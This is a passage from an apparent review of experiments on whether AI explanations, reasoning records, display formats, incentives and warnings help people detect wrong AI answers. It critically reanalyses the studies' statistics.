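A closer analysis covered 206 trials in which the student and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. These results don't suggest that explanations helped students decide whether to side with the AI. But the estimate is imprecise, and its interval is wide enough that explanations could have worked noticeably better or worse when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

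In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles with only one kind of display. Twenty worked without the AI and solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction, either on its own or with an explanation in words, a heatmap, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten, and these four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. On average, they did no better than if they had copied the AI.

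Cohen and colleagues also measured "recovery", or how often people gave the right answer when the AI's prediction was wrong. Recovery was 16.2% with explanations in words and 37.5% with probabilities, though the differences in recovery fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). On its face, this is the pattern critics of reasoning records fear, because when the AI was wrong, people with a verbal explanation went along with it or failed to find the right answer about five times out of six.

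The comparison is flawed because people with explanations and people with probabilities saw different puzzles and different systems' mistakes, which the p-value doesn't reflect. Claude wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, which its developers designed for puzzles of this type. The researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each kind of display so that every group would see six right predictions and four wrong ones. If Claude's four wrong choices looked more plausible, or if those four puzzles were harder, recovery would have been lower with any display. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to supply the counts in the prompt, so its explanations may not have been a fair test of what a capable model could write.

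The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if DCNet's top option had replaced the student's answer wherever it led the next option by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, entirely because more of the correct predictions would have been accepted. Recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule would also have accepted some wrong predictions that students had overruled. Nobody used the rule in practice, and the calculation reuses the answers of the same 20 students.

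### Explanations of logic questions

The third experiment produced the best result for explanations in any of these studies. Eighty students each answered ten law-school logic questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5. Each question had four options and asked something such as what follows from a short argument or what would weaken it. The AI was again right on six questions and wrong on four.

| What the group saw (20 people each) | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
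|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations answered significantly more questions correctly than any other group (p < 0.001), and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Persuasion alone can't produce this pattern, because people who had only become more willing to agree with the AI would also have followed it more often when it was wrong, and so corrected its mistakes less often.

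Most of the gain still came from people following correct predictions. Of the 24-point difference between the first two rows, 16 points came from the six questions the AI got right and 8 from the four it got wrong. Even with explanations, people answered incorrectly more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

The gain in recovery is also less certain than the gain in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, to two decimal places, and the same effect size for both outcomes, so one of the two results is probably a copying error. The 20-point difference in recovery is based on only four wrong predictions. Judging by the percentages alone, and assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, it would be modestly significant (p ≈ 0.04) before any correction for comparing several groups.

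Someone who rejects a wrong prediction still has three options left, only one of which is right, so the recovery rate doesn't directly show how many mistakes people detected. A person who rejected every wrong prediction and then guessed would recover a third of the time, which is more than the prediction-only group managed. The students with explanations may therefore have been better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or they may have spotted about as many and been better at finding the right answer afterwards. Either way, they rejected only about 11% of the correct predictions and at least 47.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of at least 1.17, twice as high as that of any group in the study by Palod and colleagues. Making the same estimate for the prediction-only group would require knowing how often its members swapped one wrong answer for another.

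The probabilities, which had worked best on the visual puzzles, did not help here. ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability even when the answer was wrong. These probabilities also differed in kind from DCNet's, because the researchers got them by asking ChatGPT-5 for a confidence rating for each option and showed people its replies.

Expert authorship also did not guarantee a useful explanation. People who saw expert explanations scored seven points higher than the prediction-only group, but 17 points lower than people who read ChatGPT-5's. The expert explanations came from materials that Bansal and colleagues had used for law-school questions. They had shortened a commercial test-preparation guide's explanations of correct answers to at most two sentences each, and had written the explanations of the other options themselves.

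Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. They suggest that written explanations suit written arguments, but that when the problem is about shapes, readers have to translate the explanation back into the picture. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their AI systems, explanations and probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

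### Why do two studies of logic questions disagree?

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, people solved about 61% of the problems when they saw GPT-5's reasoning summaries and 62% when they saw only its answers.

Small studies do produce exaggerated results, but chance in the choice of participants probably can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for the gain in the smaller study is about 12 to 36 points, and the interval for the difference in the larger one is about −5 to 3. The two intervals are about 9 points apart. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to both results, because each study used only ten, and an explanation that makes one argument clear may not help with another.

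In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw only the prediction scored well below the AI and rejected more than a third of its correct predictions, so they had a lot to gain from believing it more often. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the model was right only half the time, and people who saw only its answer scored almost 12 points above it. A record that made these people more trusting would have helped them much less.

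This accounts for some of the 16 points that came from following correct predictions, but not for the other eight points, which came from questions where trusting the AI led to the wrong answer.

The records also differed in content. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing its content and how it related to the argument. A reasoning summary describes how the model arrived at the answer it chose, while notes on every option also give people who doubt that answer alternatives to consider. Suppose the syrup question had offered a choice of 40, 50, 60 and 72 ml. A summary would describe how the model got to 60. Notes on every option would also cover 50, and might explain that it would be right if the syrup contained 24 mg per ml, which the parent could check against the label.

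The same feature may explain why people who read the two-sided arguments in the study by Palod and colleagues accepted the fewest wrong answers. Neither study tested this directly, and a note on an option the model wrongly rejected could equally lead readers to reject the right answer.

The studies also differed in how people used the AI. The students saw the prediction and explanation in a fixed display beside the question, while participants in the larger study had to write to the model in a chat window. Writing to the model takes some effort and may lead people to think about the problem in their own way. It may also let people without a summary ask the model for its reasons, which would make them more like the group with a summary.

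Motivation probably played some part. The students received 10 shekels for every correct answer, with a guaranteed minimum of 20, so reading an explanation carefully could earn them more, whereas the bonus in the larger study didn't depend on how many problems people solved. The students also all had backgrounds in science or engineering, so they may have been unusually good at following a compact argument.

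The larger study is the better guide for someone using a commercial chatbot, because it tested the kind of summary that companies offer, in the setting where people see it. The smaller study suggests that the same family of models can produce something more useful when asked to discuss every option, at least when the options are known in advance, which they aren't for most questions people ask a chatbot.

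## Can people find the faulty step in a record, and does its format matter?

People usually notice a planted error in a short solution to an easy problem, and they can often name the step that contains it. In two recent experiments, participants who named a step picked the right one between 52% and 95% of the time, depending on the format. Readers in one experiment did better with diagrams and highlighting than with plain text, but readers in the other did best with plain steps. In a third experiment, on moral judgements, people overlooked missing steps far more often than false ones.

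### Noticing an error and finding it

Lim and colleagues showed students solutions that stated a plan and then carried it out. Readers noticed that something was wrong in 23 of the 24 faulty solutions in this format. They identified the faulty step in 12 of these, named a sound step in nine, and couldn't locate the error in two. Counting only rejections would therefore give a detection rate of 96%, even though readers found the error in only half of the faulty solutions.

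The difference matters to the reader too. A parent who rejects the 60 ml only because they misremember the prescription as three doses a day would give the child 45 ml, and each dose would still be 20% too large.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Runtao Zhou and colleagues took faulty solutions from an existing collection with nine types of error. In the syrup example, a calculation error would be 120 ÷ 5 = 20, a misread value would be a 25 kg child, and a wrong operation would be multiplying 300 by 24 instead of dividing. The other types were miscounting, contradiction, a missing step, an invented detail, a faulty unit conversion and a wrong formula. A language model labelled the parts of each solution and marked the faulty step, so that the same error could appear in every format. Participants marked the solution as correct or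 incorrect and, if incorrect, typed the number of the faulty step.

Lim and colleagues instead gave readers a list of the steps, plus "No error" and "I cannot determine". They counted "I cannot determine" as noticing an error but calculated localisation only from readers who named a step, so the localisation rates are higher than they would be as a share of all faulty solutions. For plain steps, 21 of the 22 readers who named a step were right (95.5%), but the share of all 24 faulty solutions is 87.5%. For the plan-first format, the two figures are 57.1% and 50%.

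Missing steps are hard to score because readers have no faulty line to identify. If the syrup record omitted step 3 and went straight to 300 ÷ 20 = 15 ml, the experimenter would have to decide whether a reader who identified the division as the error had found the missing step.

### One solution in four displays

Zhou and colleagues had 125 undergraduates at two American universities each check ten solutions to school word problems, all in one of four formats. The first format presented the solution as paragraphs of text. The other three were interactive, and they placed the problem next to the solution, listed the known quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. One of these showed the text one step at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back. Another turned the steps into lines of simplified computer code, and the last drew them as a graph, with a box for each quantity and arrows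 for the operations.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Code-like steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step named | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Readers of each interactive format did significantly better than readers of plain text on both accuracy measures, though the differences for interactive text were only just significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how accurately people judged the solutions, so the study doesn't show that a graph is better than text with the same aids. The benefit could come from the colours, the list of quantities or the buttons, which Zhou and colleagues did not test separately.

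The first row of the table is hard to interpret because nine of each participant's ten solutions were faulty. Someone who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so each group made only about 31 judgments of correct solutions. If a group wrongly rejected 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the study could barely measure false alarms.

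Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they considered too tiring. They could have avoided the imbalance by giving each person five correct and five faulty solutions and rotating the error types between people.

Even so, the totals limit what the detection rates could be. The plain-text group judged an average of 7.35 solutions out of ten correctly. If everyone in the group recognised the correct solution, they caught an average of 6.35 of the nine faulty ones (71%). If everyone rejected it, they caught 7.35 (82%). The equivalent range for the graph group is 84% to 95%, so this group caught more errors whatever its false-alarm rate. The ranges for interactive text (78% to 90%) and code-like steps (81% to 92%) overlap with the plain-text range, so for those two formats the totals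 alone don't rule out that people just rejected more solutions, whether correct or faulty.

Greater suspicion alone is unlikely to explain these results. The group named the faulty step about 80% of the time. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would have been right only 14% to 25% of the time.

The statistics contain at least one error. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, localisation and time, but three such different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical statistics. The result also looks implausible for time, because the averages differ by at most seven seconds while individual times have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. The comparisons between pairs of formats have separate results, and none is significant for time. The study therefore provides good evidence that the interactive formats helped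 people find errors, but not that they made checking faster.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats within each error type and found no significant differences. They take the generally higher scores for interactive formats as a sign that these formats help across error types. But with about 31 readers per format for each type, the comparisons could easily fail to detect that the benefit is large for some types and absent for others.

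All four groups saw a record, so the experiment can't show whether any of these displays is better than an answer alone. The participants had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school and could probably have solved the problems themselves in about the time they spent checking. The results may therefore not apply to less able readers.

### Six ways to organise a solution

Lim and colleagues varied how the solution itself was organised. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in six versions of one problem, some correct and some faulty. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful.

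| Format | Noticed an error in faulty solutions | Named the right step, if they named one | False alarms on correct solutions | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
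| Several attempts with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with plans and smaller problems but check better with plain steps. The false-alarm rate was lower with plain steps (7.7%, two responses) than with the plan-first format (19.2%, five responses), but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time if the format had no effect on false alarms.

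The difference in how often people located the faulty step is more convincing. If the responses are independent, a gap as wide as that between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. However, six formats make 15 possible pairs, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a figure below about 0.3%.

The sample of errors is also very small. Lim and colleagues planted errors in six solutions for each of these two formats, so about four people saw each error. If two of the plan-first errors were especially hard to locate, they could account for eight of the nine wrong choices. People might do much better with the plan-first format on six different errors.

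The scoring could also have put some formats at a disadvantage. Suppose the plan for the syrup problem says "divide the dose by 20 mg per ml", and the execution then gives 300 ÷ 20 = 15 ml. A reader who spots the wrong concentration could reasonably name either line, but only one counts as the planted error. The template format could repeat an error in a similar way, and it had the lowest localisation rate (52.2%). With smaller problems, where each question has its own answer, the rate was 90.5%. Comparing the steps people named with the planted ones would show whether repetition explains the pattern.

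People who found the faulty step didn't always understand what was wrong with it. When Lim and colleagues asked them, only 43 of 109 answers matched the type of error the researchers had planted. In the plan-first format, none of the 12 answers matched. Some readers whose answers didn't match may have guessed the step, while others may have understood the error but chosen a different label. For example, a reader could label "20 mg per ml" an incorrect calculation or an incorrect fact, depending on whether they think of the division or its result.

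#### Did people prefer the wrong format?

The evidence for a conflict between preference and performance is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The plan-first format beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11 overall, so one person switching between them would have produced a tie. Sixteen people said plain steps made incorrect steps easiest to detect, while six chose the plan-first format. Plain steps also received the highest average ratings for intended reliance (4.04 out of 5, against 3.88 for plan-first) and ease of understanding (4.12 against 3.62).

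Lim and colleagues point out that people considered the series of smaller problems best for locating errors, even though this format had the highest false-alarm rate. But it also had the second-highest localisation rate, so people were nearly right to prefer it for that purpose. Its false-alarm rate is also hard to compare with that of plain steps, because the mix of problems was different. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problem and template formats, so all the plain-step solutions to those questions were correct.

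Participants' answers about confidence differed more clearly from their performance. Sixteen people said the plan-first format helped them feel most confident about whether to trust the model's reasoning, compared with four for plain steps, but participants found errors far less often in the plan-first format.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants' ratings of the formats mostly matched their performance. They were most satisfied with the graph, which also produced the best performance, and least satisfied with plain text. But they found the code-like version the most engaging and were most interested in using interactive text to study mathematics. Each person used only one format, so these ratings don't show what people would choose after trying all four.

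### Why did structure help in one study but not the other?

Zhou and colleagues kept the content of each solution the same and changed its display, while Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem again with a different prompt for every format. Their plan-first solutions contained a plan that the plain steps lacked, so readers had more text to check and sometimes two places to look for the same error.

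The "plain" formats also differed. Zhou's plain text ran in paragraphs, while Lim's readers saw separate steps that they could select from a list. Lim's plain steps are therefore closer to Zhou's interactive text, without the colours and buttons. Both results are consistent with the view that splitting a solution into clear steps helps readers, and that adding a plan to those steps doesn't help them find errors, but neither study tested this directly.

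The choice of problems and errors might also matter. Zhou's participants checked only arithmetic, with nine types of error, whereas Lim's checked arithmetic, factual questions or logic puzzles, with two types. A graph that shows which quantities go into each operation could make it obvious that a solution used the wrong number, but there may be nothing similar to draw for a factual question about two film directors.

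Lim's participants could also compare six versions of the same problem, which may be why they noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format. Comparing versions would have helped them less in identifying the faulty step.

Zhou's result deserves more weight because the study used a much larger set of errors. It drew faulty solutions from a pool of 450, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones would have had little effect on the averages. It also isolated the effect of format better, since each format presented the same content. An experimenter could test whether the studies really conflict by showing solutions with and without a plan, each as both ordinary text and an interactive display.

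### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. They showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk participants one picture with a short description of a situation, along with the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, but did not have to locate it. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

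GPT-4 wrote the original reasoning, and the researchers checked it for errors. They created the flawed versions with a procedure that found a sentence important to the verdict and deleted it, reversed its claim or added a detail that was not in the picture or description. A model then checked that each altered text contained the intended error and no other kind.

People reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound texts. The rates depended heavily on whether the verdict matched the one most people had given when the scenarios were first labelled.

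| Reasoning | Error reported, majority verdict | Error reported, opposite verdict | Trust, majority verdict (1 to 7) | Trust, opposite verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. People gave an average trust rating of 3.10 to contradictory reasoning that reached the majority verdict, but only 1.97 to sound reasoning that reached the opposite verdict. Flaws in the reasoning also reduced trust, but none reduced it as much as a minority verdict did.

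Park and colleagues suggest that people often overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome. Their figures support this: people reported missing steps 17 percentage points more often when they saw the opposite verdict than when they saw the majority verdict. But they also raised false alarms on sound reasoning 23 points more often. Disagreement seems to have made people more willing to report errors without making them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, at least where the flaw was a missing step.

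It is also unclear whether every missing step was a real error. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, people leave out obvious premises in ordinary conversation, so participants may have filled the gaps without objecting. In the syrup calculation, a missing line about the number of doses would be harmless to a parent who had the prescription in front of them, but a missing conversion from milligrams to millilitres would leave out the step that needed checking. Missing steps also appear to be common in practice. When GPT-5.2 graded unaltered reasoning from six models, omissions were the most frequent type of error it found.

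Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps". The effect looked strongest for missing steps. Park and colleagues describe these rates as averages over the three types of flawed reasoning, but flawed texts alone should average about 58%. The rates therefore seem to include sound reasoning too, so part of the decrease may be fewer false alarms.

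In Park's study, wording had no significant effect on trust, whereas Sun and colleagues found that a closing statement of certainty raised it. The results may differ because Sun's participants saw both "sure" and "unsure" statements and could compare them, while Park's participants each saw only one text.

Recruitment through Mechanical Turk adds some doubt, because Xu and Malkin suspected many of its workers of using AI. The order of difficulty wouldn't reveal such use, because the six models that Park and colleagues tested on the same task were also worst at detecting missing steps, catching between 30% and 68% of them.

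### From short solutions to long traces

The two format studies used very short records. Zhou and colleagues used solutions of four to seven steps, and Lim and colleagues used solutions averaging fewer than four. Zhou and colleagues took their solutions from an existing set of school problems and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to convert them into the different formats. Lim and colleagues used GPT-5's visible replies, not its hidden reasoning trace. Neither study shows how well people can find an error in the long traces of current models.

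The best format could be different for a longer trace. Seven boxes fit on a screen, but with several hundred, readers would have to scroll, zoom or decide which parts to skip. An overview might then help, even though it is unnecessary for a four-step solution. A trace may also contain an error that the model later corrects, so readers would have to decide whether a false step still affects the answer.

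Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, came closer to this situation, but with easy problems and few people. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science audited traces for ten school arithmetic problems, written by two fairly small open models. The students' F1 score was 0.77. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

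Their Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Huang and colleagues also tested a system that divides a trace into a hierarchy of goals, strategies and smaller steps, sends each part to a computer program, a language model or a person, and combines their verdicts. It achieved an F1 score of 0.89 and a Brier score of 0.074. When the researchers divided the traces at random or into pieces of fixed length instead, the F1 score fell to 0.40, well below that of the students alone.

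The system's better score doesn't show that the hierarchy made the students better auditors. Programs and language models did part of the checking, and a program can verify a division without error. To measure the effect on people, the researchers would have needed to compare students reading whole traces with students reading the same traces in parts, both without machine help. With only ten problems, a few changed verdicts could also account for the difference between 0.77 and 0.89.

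Dividing up a trace also takes time. The process has five stages, and Huang and colleagues put each at 30 to 90 seconds with a general-purpose model. By comparison, the undergraduates in Zhou's study checked an entire short solution in about a minute.

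## When do people check a record, and what makes them check more?

The undergraduates in Zhou's study took about a minute to check a short solution, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors, which nobody asks of a parent using a chatbot at home. The evidence suggests that people check more when checking takes little effort and when they have something to lose from a mistake. Researchers have varied both the effort and the stakes, and have also tried warnings, delays and displays that leave out the AI's verdict. Several of these changes led people to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

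### How often people follow a wrong answer

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) let people consult ChatGPT while they answered reasoning and knowledge questions, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. According to Futurism, when the 359 participants in one experiment consulted the chatbot, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they were so inclined to accept answers (c is about 1.1) that they accepted four out of five wrong ones.

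Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people would decline to answer when they weren't sure. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some participants could consult a model that got almost all of them wrong. The researchers had told the model to answer briefly, so participants probably had little reasoning to inspect.

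Participants could decline any question. In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with it declined 6% and 3%. Across the experiments, when accuracy didn't affect pay, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. So some participants must have given up right answers they would have reached alone.

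### Checking as a choice

Many researchers have attributed this sort of behaviour to bias or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose how much effort to put in. Someone who has an AI's answer can accept it with almost no effort, redo the task from scratch, or use the record to check the answer. The verification cost is the time and effort needed to check the answer using the record.

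On this account, people check when the record makes checking much cheaper than redoing the task and when being right pays. A simple inequality captures the idea. A check is worth making if

p × s × v > k

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that checking a wrong answer leads to the right one, v is the value of being right rather than wrong, and k is the verification cost. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always works. If a right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. The inequality also implies that people will check less as models improve, because p falls.

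Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the studies, 80% of its suggestions were right. The explanation was a path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Main result |
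|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | A highlighted path, or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | People followed fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How clearly the display marked the error | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion |
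| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | People followed fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze, or a highlighted or written path | People would give up more pay for an explanation in a larger maze, and for a highlighted path over a written one |

In study 1, people given only the AI's suggestions followed more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small mazes. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could solve easily on their own. The evidence didn't show that it helped in medium mazes either, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to. In study 2, the written paths were no better than no explanation, even though they contained the same information as the highlighted ones.

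Study 4 provides the best evidence that people choose whether to check. The mazes and explanations stayed the same while the pay changed, so people must have been able to catch some errors that they missed at the lower rate. However, each participant worked at both rates in turn, and the contrast may have exaggerated the effect.

In study 3, 15 people each saw three wrong suggestions, and none of them followed any. Even if these 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of following wrong suggestions could be as high as about 7%.

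These studies mainly measured how often people followed wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* criticises them for ignoring other kinds of reliance and for not recording what people would have decided alone. People given explanations may therefore just have rejected more suggestions, whether right or wrong. This is less likely for the largest mazes, where the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy in an exploratory analysis.

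A more serious limit of the maze studies is that every wrong path contained a visible error. A language model can misread a question and then reason soundly from the misreading, and a reader who checks only the steps will find nothing wrong. The studies therefore show how much a nearly ideal record can help.

The syrup calculation is like a small maze because checking its six lines takes almost as long as working out the dose from the label, so the record saves the parent very little time. A schedule for three medicines with doses that change every few days would take far longer to redo, and a good record of it could save much more time.

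### What a reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, conclude that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. How much an explanation helps people do that depends on the task as well as the record.

A path through a maze is close to ideal for checking, because following a path takes much less effort than finding one. A valid path confirms that the exit can be reached, but if the suggested path crosses a wall, another route may still lead to the same exit.

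A cited passage can make an answer just as easy to check. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the record points to a sentence in a trusted source that says Ulm, the reader only has to read that sentence. Highlighting a passage is much less useful for deciding whether a film review is positive. In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

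Medical judgements are usually harder to verify. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust its reasoning. But the patient could still have cancer, so the doctor has to examine the scan from the beginning. If the AI highlights a mark inside the lung, the doctor knows where to look but must still judge what the mark is. Predictions are even harder to verify, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Participants in studies of explanation often predict whether a particular person will commit another crime, and no record could let them confirm the answer at the time.

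Fok and Weld support their view with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that it did not in the other 24, and only three of those teams did better than either alone. In those three cases, teams that saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

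This split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. For example, they classed an interactive version of written reasons for answers about long texts as verifiable, but a fixed version as not verifiable. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how checkable each explanation is before they see the results.

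Suppose an AI is asked which of three exits has the shortest route. Based on the theory, Fok and Weld expect that showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because the reader can't compare it with anything. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit will help. The explanations that worked well for Cohen and colleagues' students had this form, with a note on every option instead of an argument for only one.

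### Paying people to be right

In their last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues added payment for half of the participants, who earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the others people had to request it.

| Without payment → with payment | 812 people | 843 people | 853 people |
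|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, AI available | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Correct answers, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Questions declined, AI available | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Questions declined, no AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Requests for the AI's answer, out of 6 | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | (automatic) |

Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more questions correctly, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. In the experiment with 843 people, anyone could avoid a loss by declining every question. The averages imply that people with the AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with three cents for people without it.

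Payment also barely lowered people's confidence. In the experiment with 812 people, those who had the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 76 out of 100 without payment and 74 with it.

The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so the improvement may not reflect more checking. Participants who wanted to be right could ignore the AI, decline or search for the film, but an answer such as "the turtle is green" gave them no reasoning to inspect. In the maze study, payment may have helped more because people could put the extra effort into following a path. But the two studies used different tasks and payment amounts, so neither shows how much of the benefit of payment depends on having a good record.

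Shaw and Nave also tested payment and time pressure. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted a mistaken AI still tended to become less accurate and more confident under either condition.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to stop people from accepting an answer as soon as it appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) again used photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and it explained each suggested replacement by describing its flavour and the carbohydrate saved.

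Participants saw the suggestion and explanation either immediately or only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Each of the 199 people in the analysis used two of these designs. The results for the three delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study reports them together and can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

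| Right ingredient identified | No AI | Immediate explanation | Delayed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the delay more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. But people without AI did far better on the same questions, and the delay restored less than half of the accuracy people lost by using the AI.

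Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they identified the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions with an immediate explanation and 67% with a delayed one. A parent who works out the syrup dose before looking at the model's answer is better placed to notice a wrong 60 ml, but may also keep their own wrong answer when the model is right.

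### Warnings, highlighted words and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people each to answer two law-school logic questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers varied how the advice looked.

One group saw the model's answer and its explanation. A second group saw the same text with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group read an argument for the answer that never stated the answer.

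The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Bo and colleagues don't report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from the two rates.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
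| Response bias, c | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Highlighting and hidden answers led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more right advice, although that difference could be due to chance. Highlighting barely changed d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, so it mainly made them more suspicious.

The disclaimer is the exception, because people who saw it followed more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), but this result is fragile. They measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed, and this ratio can rise when people follow less of both kinds of advice. For example, if the two shares fall from 80% and 70% to 50% and 40%, the ratio rises from 1.14 to 1.25,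 while d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, falls slightly.

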